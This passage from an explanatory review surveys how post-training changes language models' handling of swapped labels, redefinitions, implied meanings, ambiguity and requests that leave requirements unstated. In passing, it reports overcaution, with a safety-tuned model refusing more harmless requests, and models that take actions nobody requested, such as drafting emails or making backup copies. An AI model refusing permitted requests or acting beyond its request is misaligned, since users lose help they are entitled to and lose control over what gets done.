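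The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. The added text seems to have preserved a broad tendency to refuse requests without making the model better at telling which ones are harmful. Equal refusal rates after fine-tuning may have hidden this because a count of refusals doesn't show how probable each refusal was. A model that gives refusal a 60 per cent probability and one that gives it 95 per cent both refuse if they pick the more probable option, but a small update could change the first model's response without changing the second's.

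### From maths answers to open-ended requests

All three formats in *Echo Chamber* treat the prompt as a problem to solve, and RL changed how the model set out its solution. The experiment didn't test how a model interprets a request, such as whether someone who asks for a tiramisu recipe wants a full method or a link. To test that in the same way, researchers would need a corpus in which identical requests receive answers that fit different purposes, with each answer marked to show its purpose.

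The reward would also differ. A maths result is right or wrong, so training favours formats that produce correct answers. For an open-ended request, a reward model or a person has to judge the response, and that judgement depends on how the judge interprets the request. Training could favour a reading because the judges share it, even if many users mean something else.

The same selection process should apply to readings of instructions, but how many readings survive probably depends on the cues in the prompts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model kept two methods because each problem contained a cue to which one would work. A bare request often has no such cue, so it is more like a GSM8K problem that any format could answer. One reading would then probably take over for such requests, while other requests kept their own readings.

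The refusal results are closer to everyday use because they concern whether a model treats a request as one to carry out. They also show that training on an unrelated task can change this, even when the training doesn't reward the change. But Lu and colleagues measured only refusal, and their models, like Zhao and colleagues', had at most about 1 billion parameters. Since the winning format changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, these experiments are a better guide to whether one reading will dominate in a large assistant than to which one will.

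## Labels that contradict their ordinary meaning

In the mathematics experiments, nothing in the prompt favoured one answer format over another, so the model's training decided which one it used. Researchers have also tried putting evidence in the prompt that contradicts what a model learned in pre-training, to see which of the two determines the answer. A simple version swaps the labels on film reviews:

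> Review: I laughed from start to finish. Label: negative
>
> Review: Two hours I'll never get back. Label: positive
>
> Review: A warm, clever film with a superb cast. Label:

Suppose the examples in a prompt label happy reviews "negative" and unhappy ones "positive". Given a new happy review, a model that follows the ordinary meaning of the words answers "positive", and one that follows the examples answers "negative". The ordinary meaning comes from pre-training and the swapped labels appear only in the prompt, so the answer shows which one the model followed. Researchers also use meaningless labels, such as "bar" for happy reviews and "foo" for unhappy ones, where the words' ordinary meaning doesn't help the model answer.

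| Labels for happy and unhappy reviews | Answer from the words' meaning | Answer from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| positive, negative | positive | positive |
| negative, positive | positive | negative |
| bar, foo | a guess | bar |

In the mixture formula, the swapped mapping starts with a very low prior and gains weight with every example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its starting odds are 1 to 10,000 and that each example is nine times as likely under it as under the ordinary reading. Five examples then bring the odds to about 6 to 1 in its favour. A model that still follows the labels' ordinary meaning after 32 examples must have started with far longer odds or learned much less from each example.

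*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* applies a Bayesian model to swapped labels on financial news. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the probability that a language model gave to the swapped label. The language model needed substantially more examples to swap labels than to take on a persona.

### Larger models and instruction tuning in 2023

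Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested whether five model families of the time would follow swapped labels in a prompt. The tasks included judging sentiment, spotting hate speech and deciding whether two questions were duplicates. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label. The researchers swapped a growing share of the labels but scored the answers against the true ones, so accuracy below 50 per cent meant that a model was following the swapped labels.

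When every label was swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, and that of Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that models become able to override a label's ordinary meaning as they get larger, although larger models presumably have stronger expectations to override.

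Meaningless labels gave a similar pattern. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored at about chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it.

The researchers studied instruction tuning by comparing the PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM. With meaningless labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than its base model. With swapped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, even when every example contradicted the labels' ordinary meaning. Instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn new mappings, but it strengthened their reliance on ordinary meaning more.

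That conclusion applies to one recipe. Text-davinci-002, which followed swapped labels better than any PaLM model, had also been post-trained. Wei and colleagues left the OpenAI models out of this comparison because they could not tell whether GPT-3 and InstructGPT had the same base models.

### Symbol tuning

Two months later, largely the same team published a remedy in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of characters from a set of about 30,000. None of the training examples had swapped labels.

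The researchers then tested the models on swapped labels, this time counting an answer as right if it followed the swap. Average scores rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one, matching or slightly exceeding those of the original PaLM base models. The average was still close to chance, so "restored" means only that the models regained what they had lost in instruction tuning. On some datasets, though, they clearly followed the swap, which Flan-PaLM had not done on any.

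The tendency to read labels by their ordinary meaning probably comes from what the training examples reward, not from fine-tuning itself. Symbol tuning is also supervised fine-tuning, and adding it after instruction tuning did not strengthen the tendency. In ordinary instruction data, labels have their usual meanings, so a model can answer correctly while paying little attention to how the prompt's examples use them. Symbol tuning uses arbitrary labels such as "foo", so the model has to work out what they stand for from the examples.

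When Wei and colleagues raised the share of symbol data relative to instruction data, the models followed swapped labels more often, which supports this explanation. Since symbol tuning removes the instructions as well as the usual labels, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on prompts with instructions and ordinary labels from 63.9 to 57.6 per cent, while the larger models improved slightly.

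Studies of factual knowledge suggest the same cause. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that during instruction tuning, models at first rely more on information in the prompt, then less and less. A workshop version of the paper traces the decline to training examples in which the prompt agrees with what the model already knows. Such examples teach the model little about what to do when the two conflict.

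In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in newer models, namely Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Their tasks require a model to set aside its usual answer, though they don't use swapped labels. For example, a model must predict how a particular person will answer a survey question from that person's earlier answers. The instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general ability tests, they were worse in only 2 of 24 comparisons and better in 8.

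Sorensen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base models on many tasks of this kind instead. On new multiple-choice tasks, the fine-tuned models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, exceeded it in 3 and fell below it in 2. Here too, post-training with different content avoided most of the loss.

According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), the further a model is trained towards one of two opposing positions, the harder it is to steer towards the other with a prompt. A weaker KL penalty makes this worse, as the tilt formula would suggest.

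### An override rate of zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the swapped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task, and concludes that a few examples cannot redefine what labels mean to models of this size.

Krishna Kumar compared each answer with the true label, the model's answer without examples (its prior), and the label implied by the prompt's examples. When the examples had correct labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 per cent of film reviews correctly and gave the same answer as it did without examples for 89.8 per cent, so the examples changed few of its answers.

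The override rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the label implied by swapped examples. No answer can match both, because a review whose true label is "positive" has the swapped label "negative". The override rate would therefore be zero even for a model that followed the swapped mapping perfectly. The 2023 criterion, accuracy below chance, does detect such a model, because its accuracy would be close to 0 per cent.

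Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures are more informative than the override rate. The table shows accuracy on film reviews, measured against the true labels, as the number of swapped examples grows.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

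With eight examples, the Llama base model followed the swapped mapping in nearly 63 per cent of its answers, so by the 2023 criterion it had begun to override the labels' ordinary meaning. The instruction-tuned version followed the swapped mapping less often on four of the five two-label tasks, which agrees with the PaLM results. The Gemma model's answers barely changed.

The test was also harder than the 2023 test. It used at most 8 examples in total instead of 32, and accuracy was still falling steeply at 8 for both Llama models. Each prompt began with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which favours the ordinary meaning of those words.

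Other experiments confirm that small models can learn swapped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested learned them to some degree, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a Mistral model sorted online text into "benign" and "illicit". It did badly with swapped or meaningless labels at first, but with enough examples it did as well as it did with the ordinary labels.

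### Redefinitions stated outright

A prompt can also state the new meaning directly. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning entry, Redefine, the model has to redefine π as 462 and then give the first digit of π. In every series of models tested, the largest did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the largest models scored at or below chance.

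This seems to contradict the finding that larger models are better at following swapped labels. One possible explanation is that larger models have stronger expectations but also learn more from examples. Thirty-two consistent examples are enough to overcome those expectations, but a single sentence may not be.

The best recent models no longer have this difficulty. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran the same 1,244 Redefine questions on three recent models. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0. Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98 per cent. These scores don't measure how readily the models infer a mapping from examples, but they make the 2023 results a poor guide to what current models can do.

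A word's ordinary meaning can still affect a model's probabilities when its answer is right. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" means "forest" and asked for a related word. In one example, a small Gemma model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". When the prompt gave the same definition to a word with weak associations, the ratio was about 17 million. The ordinary meaning interfered this way in all 11 models tested, and more strongly where the model had a stronger preference for the familiar association.

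Instruction tuning reduced this interference, although it had made Flan-PaLM worse at following swapped labels. The results may differ because instruction tuning gives models much more practice in doing what a prompt states than in working out an unusual rule from examples.

However, a model doesn't always follow a definition it has been given. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". For sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray", the average probability of the redefined word (here, "letter") rose from 0 to 59 per cent. But when the instruction was followed by a sentence using "mouse" in its normal sense, the model went back to preferring "mouse".

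Models can also adopt a new meaning when they shouldn't. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave familiar Mandarin words new meanings, for example making the word for "programmer" mean "apple", and asked nine models to translate sentences into English. The models used the new meaning in 75 per cent of translations, and still did so in 60 per cent when told to ignore it. They used it less for common words (71 per cent) than for rare ones (79 per cent), which fits the idea that meanings seen more often in pre-training are harder to override.

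When the prompt told GPT-5.5 not to use the new meaning, it still did so in 29 per cent of translations, but reasoning before answering reduced this to zero. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which then used the new meaning almost every time, whatever the instruction. A model that often follows redefinitions therefore may not understand when they apply.

### When the definition is missing

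Contracts and manuals often define a familiar word in one place and use it in another. Wu and Xiao describe a contract in which "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the wrong answer when asked about a similar name that was not on the list, but answered correctly once it had the definition.

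The researchers also asked questions about an invented trading desk and restaurant group without giving the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5 per cent wrong when the question depended on a redefined common word, compared with 12.7 per cent for invented words and 4.2 per cent for words in their usual sense. The model followed redefinitions almost perfectly when they were stated, but fell back on ordinary meaning when the prompt gave it no reason to do otherwise.

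Asking the model again is a poor way to detect these errors. When Wu and Xiao sampled ten more answers to each question that DeepSeek V4 Flash had got wrong, all ten repeated the same wrong answer in 41 per cent of cases. Having the model write its own definition first raised its accuracy only from 70 to 71 per cent, while giving it the real definition raised it to 97 per cent.

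## Implied meanings and ambiguous sentences before and after post-training

A prompt that redefines a word states the new meaning outright, but speakers often leave part of what they mean unstated. Suppose someone asks a colleague on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" and the colleague replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The reply is literally another question, but the person who asked will hear a yes, with a joke about being predictable. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. Many everyday requests depend on one. For example, "Can you give me a recipe for tiramisu?" is literally a yes-or-no question about ability, but the speaker is asking for the recipe.

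Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges in which a reply implied yes or no. In one, Esther asks whether Juan can come to a party on Friday, and Juan says he has to work. For most models, the researchers added "which means yes" to one copy of the exchange and "which means no" to another, and counted the model as right if it gave the correct copy the higher probability. People averaged 86.2 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

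| Model | Kind of fine-tuning | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere base (52B) | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere command (52B) | One instruction per example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001 | One instruction per example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
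| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Training on conversations hardly helped, and neither did training on academic datasets that reuse one instruction for every example. The models that scored well above chance had trained on prompts that each had their own instruction. Ruis and colleagues could not be certain that this training caused the higher scores, because OpenAI and Cohere did not publish their full training methods. Their best evidence comes from Cohere's two models, because Cohere fine-tuned the command model from the base model in the table.

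The two Cohere models scored almost the same without examples, but the command model was 10 points ahead when given five. The examples seem to have clarified the task more than they taught implicature, since the command model did no worse when Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random labels. It could apparently work out implied meanings, but had trouble with the yes-or-no format without examples.

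### Checkpoints from each stage

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, studied the same question by comparing checkpoints of open models from each stage of training. They also asked for a written explanation instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their dataset, ALTPRAG, includes the gym exchange and pairs the joking reply with a plainer one, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up." Both replies mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one of them and why someone might choose it over the other.

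GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such pairs along with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked the pairs and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each pair gives two test items, one per reply, for 1,300 in total. The 22 models were six families at three stages each (base, SFT and DPO) and four Qwen3 base models.

GPT-4.1 scored each explanation from 1 to 10 against the reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and DPO models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from two stages side by side, and the table shows how often it chose the one from the later stage.

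| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The exception is OLMo-2-32B, whose base model beat its SFT version by 56.7 to 43.2 per cent. Yu and colleagues overlook this result when they write that the order from base to SFT to DPO holds at every scale. The result is unlikely to be a misprint, because the DPO version also won more often against the SFT version than against the base model. SFT's advantage shrank with size in the Llama models too. A large base model may already explain replies about as well as the fine-tuning examples would teach it to.

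The amount of pre-training also mattered. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter base model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48. OLMo-2-7B, about four times its size but trained on 4 trillion tokens, averaged 6.13. The two models differ in other ways too, but a good part of this ability evidently comes from pre-training.

### Better understanding or better explanations?

The choice of references and judge makes the gains harder to interpret. GPT-4o drafted the references and GPT-4.1 judged the answers, so both standards came from one company's chatbots. An explanation written like a chatbot's could score well partly because it resembles the reference. Yu and colleagues checked the judge against two trained annotators, and the agreement was reasonable, with a correlation of at least 0.65 between their scores at every stage. But people may also prefer a fluent, well-organised paragraph, so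 their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of style.

Other choices favoured the base models. All three stages received the same prompt, the template that Lin and colleagues designed to make base models answer like assistants. The paper describes the test as zero-shot, but according to its appendix, the template kept its example answers. The SFT and DPO models may have done worse with this template than they would in their usual chat format. The judge could also mark incoherent answers "Invalid", and the averages exclude those answers. A base model's score of 6 is therefore the average of only its valid answers when given a long prompt with instructions on how to behave.

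One printed set of answers shows why it is hard to separate understanding from explanation. A house painter carrying a heavy tray asks his brother to move a ladder. The brother could reply "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" or "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The OLMo-2-7B base model wrongly wrote that the second reply did not necessarily offer to move the ladder. The SFT model avoided this mistake by not interpreting that reply. Only the DPO model described both replies correctly, noting that in the second the brother acknowledges an oversight before offering to fix it.

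In another example, Callie arrives two hours late for Jason's dinner party and jokes about being fashionably late. The same base model treated the joke as Jason thanking her for coming. It failed to follow who was speaking, and a better style would not correct that.

The yes-or-no test requires much less explanation, and newer base models do fairly well on it. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test without examples, the OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5 and 75.5 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.7, about the same as text-davinci-001 in the original study. A base model can therefore often identify what a reply implies even when it explains the reply badly, which suggests that part of the gain on ALTPRAG comes from better explanations. Yu and colleagues repeated the test only on base models, and running it on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show how much of the gain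 remains when the model doesn't have to explain its answer.

Reasoning can also help models understand implied meanings. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to decide whether indirect answers meant yes or no. Some training examples gave only the right label, and others put a short piece of reasoning before it. The researchers scored only the labels, and training with reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points more than training with labels alone. Ruis and colleagues had found a similar effect in GPT-4, whose accuracy rose from 82.0 to 86.5 per cent when it reasoned first. In one example, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it". GPT-4 misread this as a no when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first it usually worked out that there was an unreliable bus.

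### A Chinese phrase with two meanings

In the gym exchange, the context makes one reading much better than the others. An ambiguous sentence with no context has several acceptable readings, so a model's answers show its default reading and how strong that default is.

Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, built a set of 2,414 ambiguous Chinese sentences and phrases and 3,298 unambiguous ones. They asked Qwen models to translate a selection into English, 50 times each. An English translation often has to settle on one meaning where the Chinese allows several, so it shows how the model read the Chinese without the researchers asking directly.

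One of the phrases is 保护主人的猫. Word for word it is "protect owner 的 cat", where 的 attaches a description to the noun after it. The phrase means "the cat that protects its owner" if the description is "protect owner", and "protect the owner's cat" if the description is only "owner".

| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40% | 42% |
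| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0% | 100% |

The base models' shares don't add up to 100 because some of their translations were poor or meant something else. The two smaller base models were split almost evenly between the two readings, and the larger ones produced the command more often. After tuning, each model gave the same reading all 50 times, but the smaller models' reading was the opposite of the larger models'. Someone who relied on a single translation would have no sign that the sentence could be read another way.

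The more probable reading of an ambiguous phrase can change after post-training. For a phrase that can mean either "fully sealed package" or "all the sealed packages", the Qwen3-14B base model favoured the second reading by 70 to 24 per cent, while its tuned version favoured the first by 96 to 4. Sharpening the existing probabilities alone would not have reversed the order. The chat format may have contributed, since the tuned models received the request inside their usual turn markers and the base models received it as plain text.

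Some sentences don't fit the pattern. One can mean either that someone protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. Even the base models gave the first reading in 92 to 100 per cent of translations, presumably because people write about protecting the weak far more often. Tuning could therefore do little to reduce the second reading.

### How much of the variety was ambiguity?

To measure variety across the whole set, Mo and colleagues grouped translations with the same meaning and calculated their semantic entropy,

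−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of translations in each group. The entropy is 0 if every translation means the same thing and about 0.69 if two meanings are equally common.

For ambiguous sentences, the Qwen2.5-7B base model had an average entropy of 1.61, and its tuned version 0.44. Mo and colleagues conclude that base models preserve the uncertainty in ambiguous sentences better. But an entropy of 1.61 corresponds to five equally common meanings, and most of these sentences have two. The base model also averaged 1.31 on unambiguous sentences, equivalent to nearly four meanings. Much of its variety must therefore come from mistranslations, or from paraphrases that the automatic grouping wrongly separated.

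A fairer measure is how much entropy rises when a sentence is ambiguous. The absolute rise was larger for base models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.30 before tuning and 0.06 after. Tuning made little difference to the proportional rise, though. Qwen2.5-7B's entropy was about 23 per cent higher on ambiguous sentences before tuning and 16 per cent higher after. In the other four pairs of models, the proportional rise was slightly larger after tuning. The tuned models' output still varied more on ambiguous sentences, but it varied far less overall.

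Older experiments also give reason to doubt that base models judge ambiguity well. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, used sentences such as "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope". A model that keeps both readings open should assign about equal probability to Danny and Andrei having the telescope, and should clearly favor one of them once the sentence is reworded to specify who had it. The models tested, nearly all of them base models, favored one reading about as strongly in both cases. They also often chose the wrong person when the sentence was clear, so the results may reflect poor comprehension more than a fixed default.

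### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Giving the same translation every time may not be a mistake, since nobody asked the Qwen models for variety and a human translator might well choose the same reading each time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested models on tasks where the instructions do ask for variety. For example, in 200 separate conversations, they told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70 per cent and B with probability 30 per cent. It answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time, so it had used the numbers to find the more likely answer but ignored the proportions.

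When Jang and colleagues instead asked for a list of 20 answers in the right proportions, or for the probabilities themselves, GPT-4o was nearly perfect. They measured error with the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P(x) is the share of responses giving answer x and Q(x) is the share requested. Always answering A when the target is 70 to 30 gives a distance of 0.3. Across five targets, GPT-4o's average was 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

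Newer models varied in how far their range of answers had narrowed. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 attempts. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up only 11 per cent of the time, so strong post-training evidently doesn't have to produce a single answer.

To test whether post-training causes the narrowing, Jang and colleagues computed a "tuning update" by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its tuned version. They added different amounts of this update to the base model, from none to slightly more than the full update. Every version received the same prompt, with three worked examples, so only the weights differed.

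| Share of the tuning update added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: distance from target | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: probability of its likeliest answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |
| OLMo-2-7B (SFT only): distance from target | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |

Adding more of the Qwen2.5 update moved the model's answers further from the requested proportions. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two finished models, because it separates the effect of the weights from that of the chat format. The format also has an effect. In a separate run with its usual chat markers, the fully tuned Qwen2.5 model had a distance of 0.540.

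Not all further training has the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pre-training from the same base model on a large amount of additional text, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in that comparison. The narrowing also appeared in Mistral-7B, whose published post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, so it does not require reinforcement learning.

### How post-training can do both

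ALTPRAG and the sampling experiments both include the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the same three stages of training. Its explanations of what speakers mean improved at each stage, but it became worse at producing a requested mixture of answers.

| OLMo-2-7B | ALTPRAG wins against the previous stage | Distance from the requested proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 73% | 0.321 |
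| After DPO | 80% | 0.411 |

The results are compatible because ALTPRAG measures the quality of a single response, while the sampling test measures how responses to the same prompt vary. In the mixture formula, a model can infer intent well by giving most of the weight to the reading that the context supports. Jang and colleagues' test, and an ambiguous phrase with no context, show what happens when the model concentrates its weight even though more than one answer is acceptable.

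Training that rewards single responses encourages a model to always choose the more common meaning of an ambiguous phrase. Suppose 70 per cent of people who send the phrase mean A and 30 per cent mean B. If each person sees one answer and wants it to be right, a model that always answers A satisfies 70 per cent of them, while a model that answers A and B in those same proportions satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent.

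Under the KL-penalty formula, a modest difference in reward can cause a large shift in the model's responses. Suppose the base model chooses A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^4, or about 55, and A's share rises to 99 per cent. The 30 per cent of users who mean B now almost never get what they wanted. If an earlier sentence had made A the obvious meaning, the same shift would have removed some mistakes without doing harm.

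This calculation can't explain the narrowing after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Fine-tuning data usually gives one confident answer per prompt, which probably contributes to that narrowing because the training rarely shows that a different answer would have been just as good. The calculation also assumes that judges and users read a phrase the same way.

The evidence is also incomplete, because Jang and colleagues exclude translation from their claims and Mo and colleagues did not test the OLMo checkpoints. A direct test would give each OLMo checkpoint the ambiguous phrases twice, once alone and once after a sentence that settles the meaning. If this explanation is right, later checkpoints should follow the added sentence more reliably and give less varied translations of the phrase alone.

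### Recovering the other reading

A model may retain a reading that no longer appears in its answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised the average distance from 0.19 to 0.34 when the model gave one answer at a time. When it listed 20 answers, the distance fell slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06. The model had retained its knowledge of the proportions, but its single answers no longer reflected it.

Asking a model whether a sentence is ambiguous reveals that knowledge less reliably. Many of the tuned models that Mo and colleagues questioned did about as well as guessing. Qwen3-32B sometimes found both meanings and then rejected one. Given a phrase that can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", it wrote out both, called the first more natural and answered that the phrase was unambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) proposes changing what training rewards,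 so that listing the possible readings of an ambiguous query or asking which one the user means can count as a good response.

Rewording a request can also bring back other answers. Jang and colleagues asked four tuned models five open-ended survey questions, such as what the country's most important problem is. Changing the spacing and punctuation raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, by only 0.01 on average, while using ten paraphrases of each question raised it by 0.98. Two people who want the same thing but phrase it differently may therefore get different answers, and each would get the same answer again if they repeated their wording.

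## Requests that leave requirements out

A programmer asks a coding assistant, "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" Taken literally, this is a yes-or-no question, like "Can you give me a recipe for tiramisu?", but hardly anyone means it that way. The programmer may want either a list of ideas or for the assistant to open the file and make the changes. Unlike the Chinese phrases with two meanings, the request is grammatically clear, but it leaves out who should make the changes.

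Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, warns that Claude will sometimes only make suggestions, "even if making changes might be what you intended". Developers who want edits can word the request as a command, such as "Change this function to improve its performance." They can also set the default in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. The guide includes two sample instructions for this. The first tells Claude to implement changes by default and, when the intent is unclear, to act on the most useful likely reading. The second tells it to give information and recommendations until the user explicitly asks for an edit.

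If a few sentences can switch Claude from one reading to the other, it can probably arrive at either one readily without them. It is harder to tell how strongly Claude favours one, because Anthropic writes that Claude "sometimes" replies with suggestions but labels the example as one where Claude will only suggest.

### Literal and generous readings

Guides for new models often warn developers that a default has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes the model as "trained to follow instructions more closely and more literally than its predecessors". The earlier models inferred more of what users and developers intended, so prompts written for them could stop working because they relied on rules that nobody had written down. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an unclear instruction. It doesn't define what counts as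 irrelevant, though a person would guess from the situation.

Anthropic gave similar advice for its Claude 4 models, which it had trained for "more precise instruction following" than earlier generations. Customers who liked the way older models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. For example, Anthropic recommends following "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request to include as many relevant features as possible and go beyond the basics.

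A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also reads prompts literally. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, it "does not infer requests you didn't make", so a developer who wants a formatting rule to apply to every section should say so. In code review, developers often tell the model to report only serious problems, or not to nitpick. Opus 4.8 follows such instructions more faithfully than earlier models did, so it may investigate the code just as thoroughly, find the minor bugs and leave them out of its report. A developer who counts reported bugs could conclude that the new model is worse at finding them, although it did better in Anthropic's own tests.

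The changes do not all go in one direction. Anthropic warns that two slightly older models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, tend to create extra files and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that this model, which followed Opus 4.8, occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. The sample prompt for this problem addresses a case close to the programmer's. It tells the model to report its assessment when a user asks a question or thinks out loud, and not to apply a fix until the user asks for one.

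A model can follow each instruction exactly and still do things nobody asked for, because a long task raises many questions that the instructions don't answer. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude must settle each of these questions by its best guess of what the user wants, and that more work raises more of them.

### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

The guides describe tendencies but rarely give their frequency. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. One example is a travel assistant whose prompt sets its role and tone but doesn't mention visas or the weather. If a user asks for a week's itinerary in China in July, the assistant may or may not add that the user could need a visa.

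The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some requirements from prompts that developers had published and used GPT-4o to generate others, based on likely failures and on mistakes in smaller models' output. Three people reviewed the list, and the researchers kept 20 requirements per task, each of which at least one reviewer considered important. A developer might therefore want these requirements, but some users wouldn't care about them.

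A short program or a language model checked whether each output met each requirement. The language model's judgments matched people's 95.6 per cent of the time. Each prompt stated 10 of the task's 20 requirements, in rotation, so that each requirement appeared in half the prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini (a reasoning model from OpenAI) and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 93.1 in the worst case. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement in at least 98 per cent of its outputs. That figure excludes requirements that a model met in, for example, 90 per cent of its outputs, so models met the average unstated requirement more often than 41.1 per cent might suggest.

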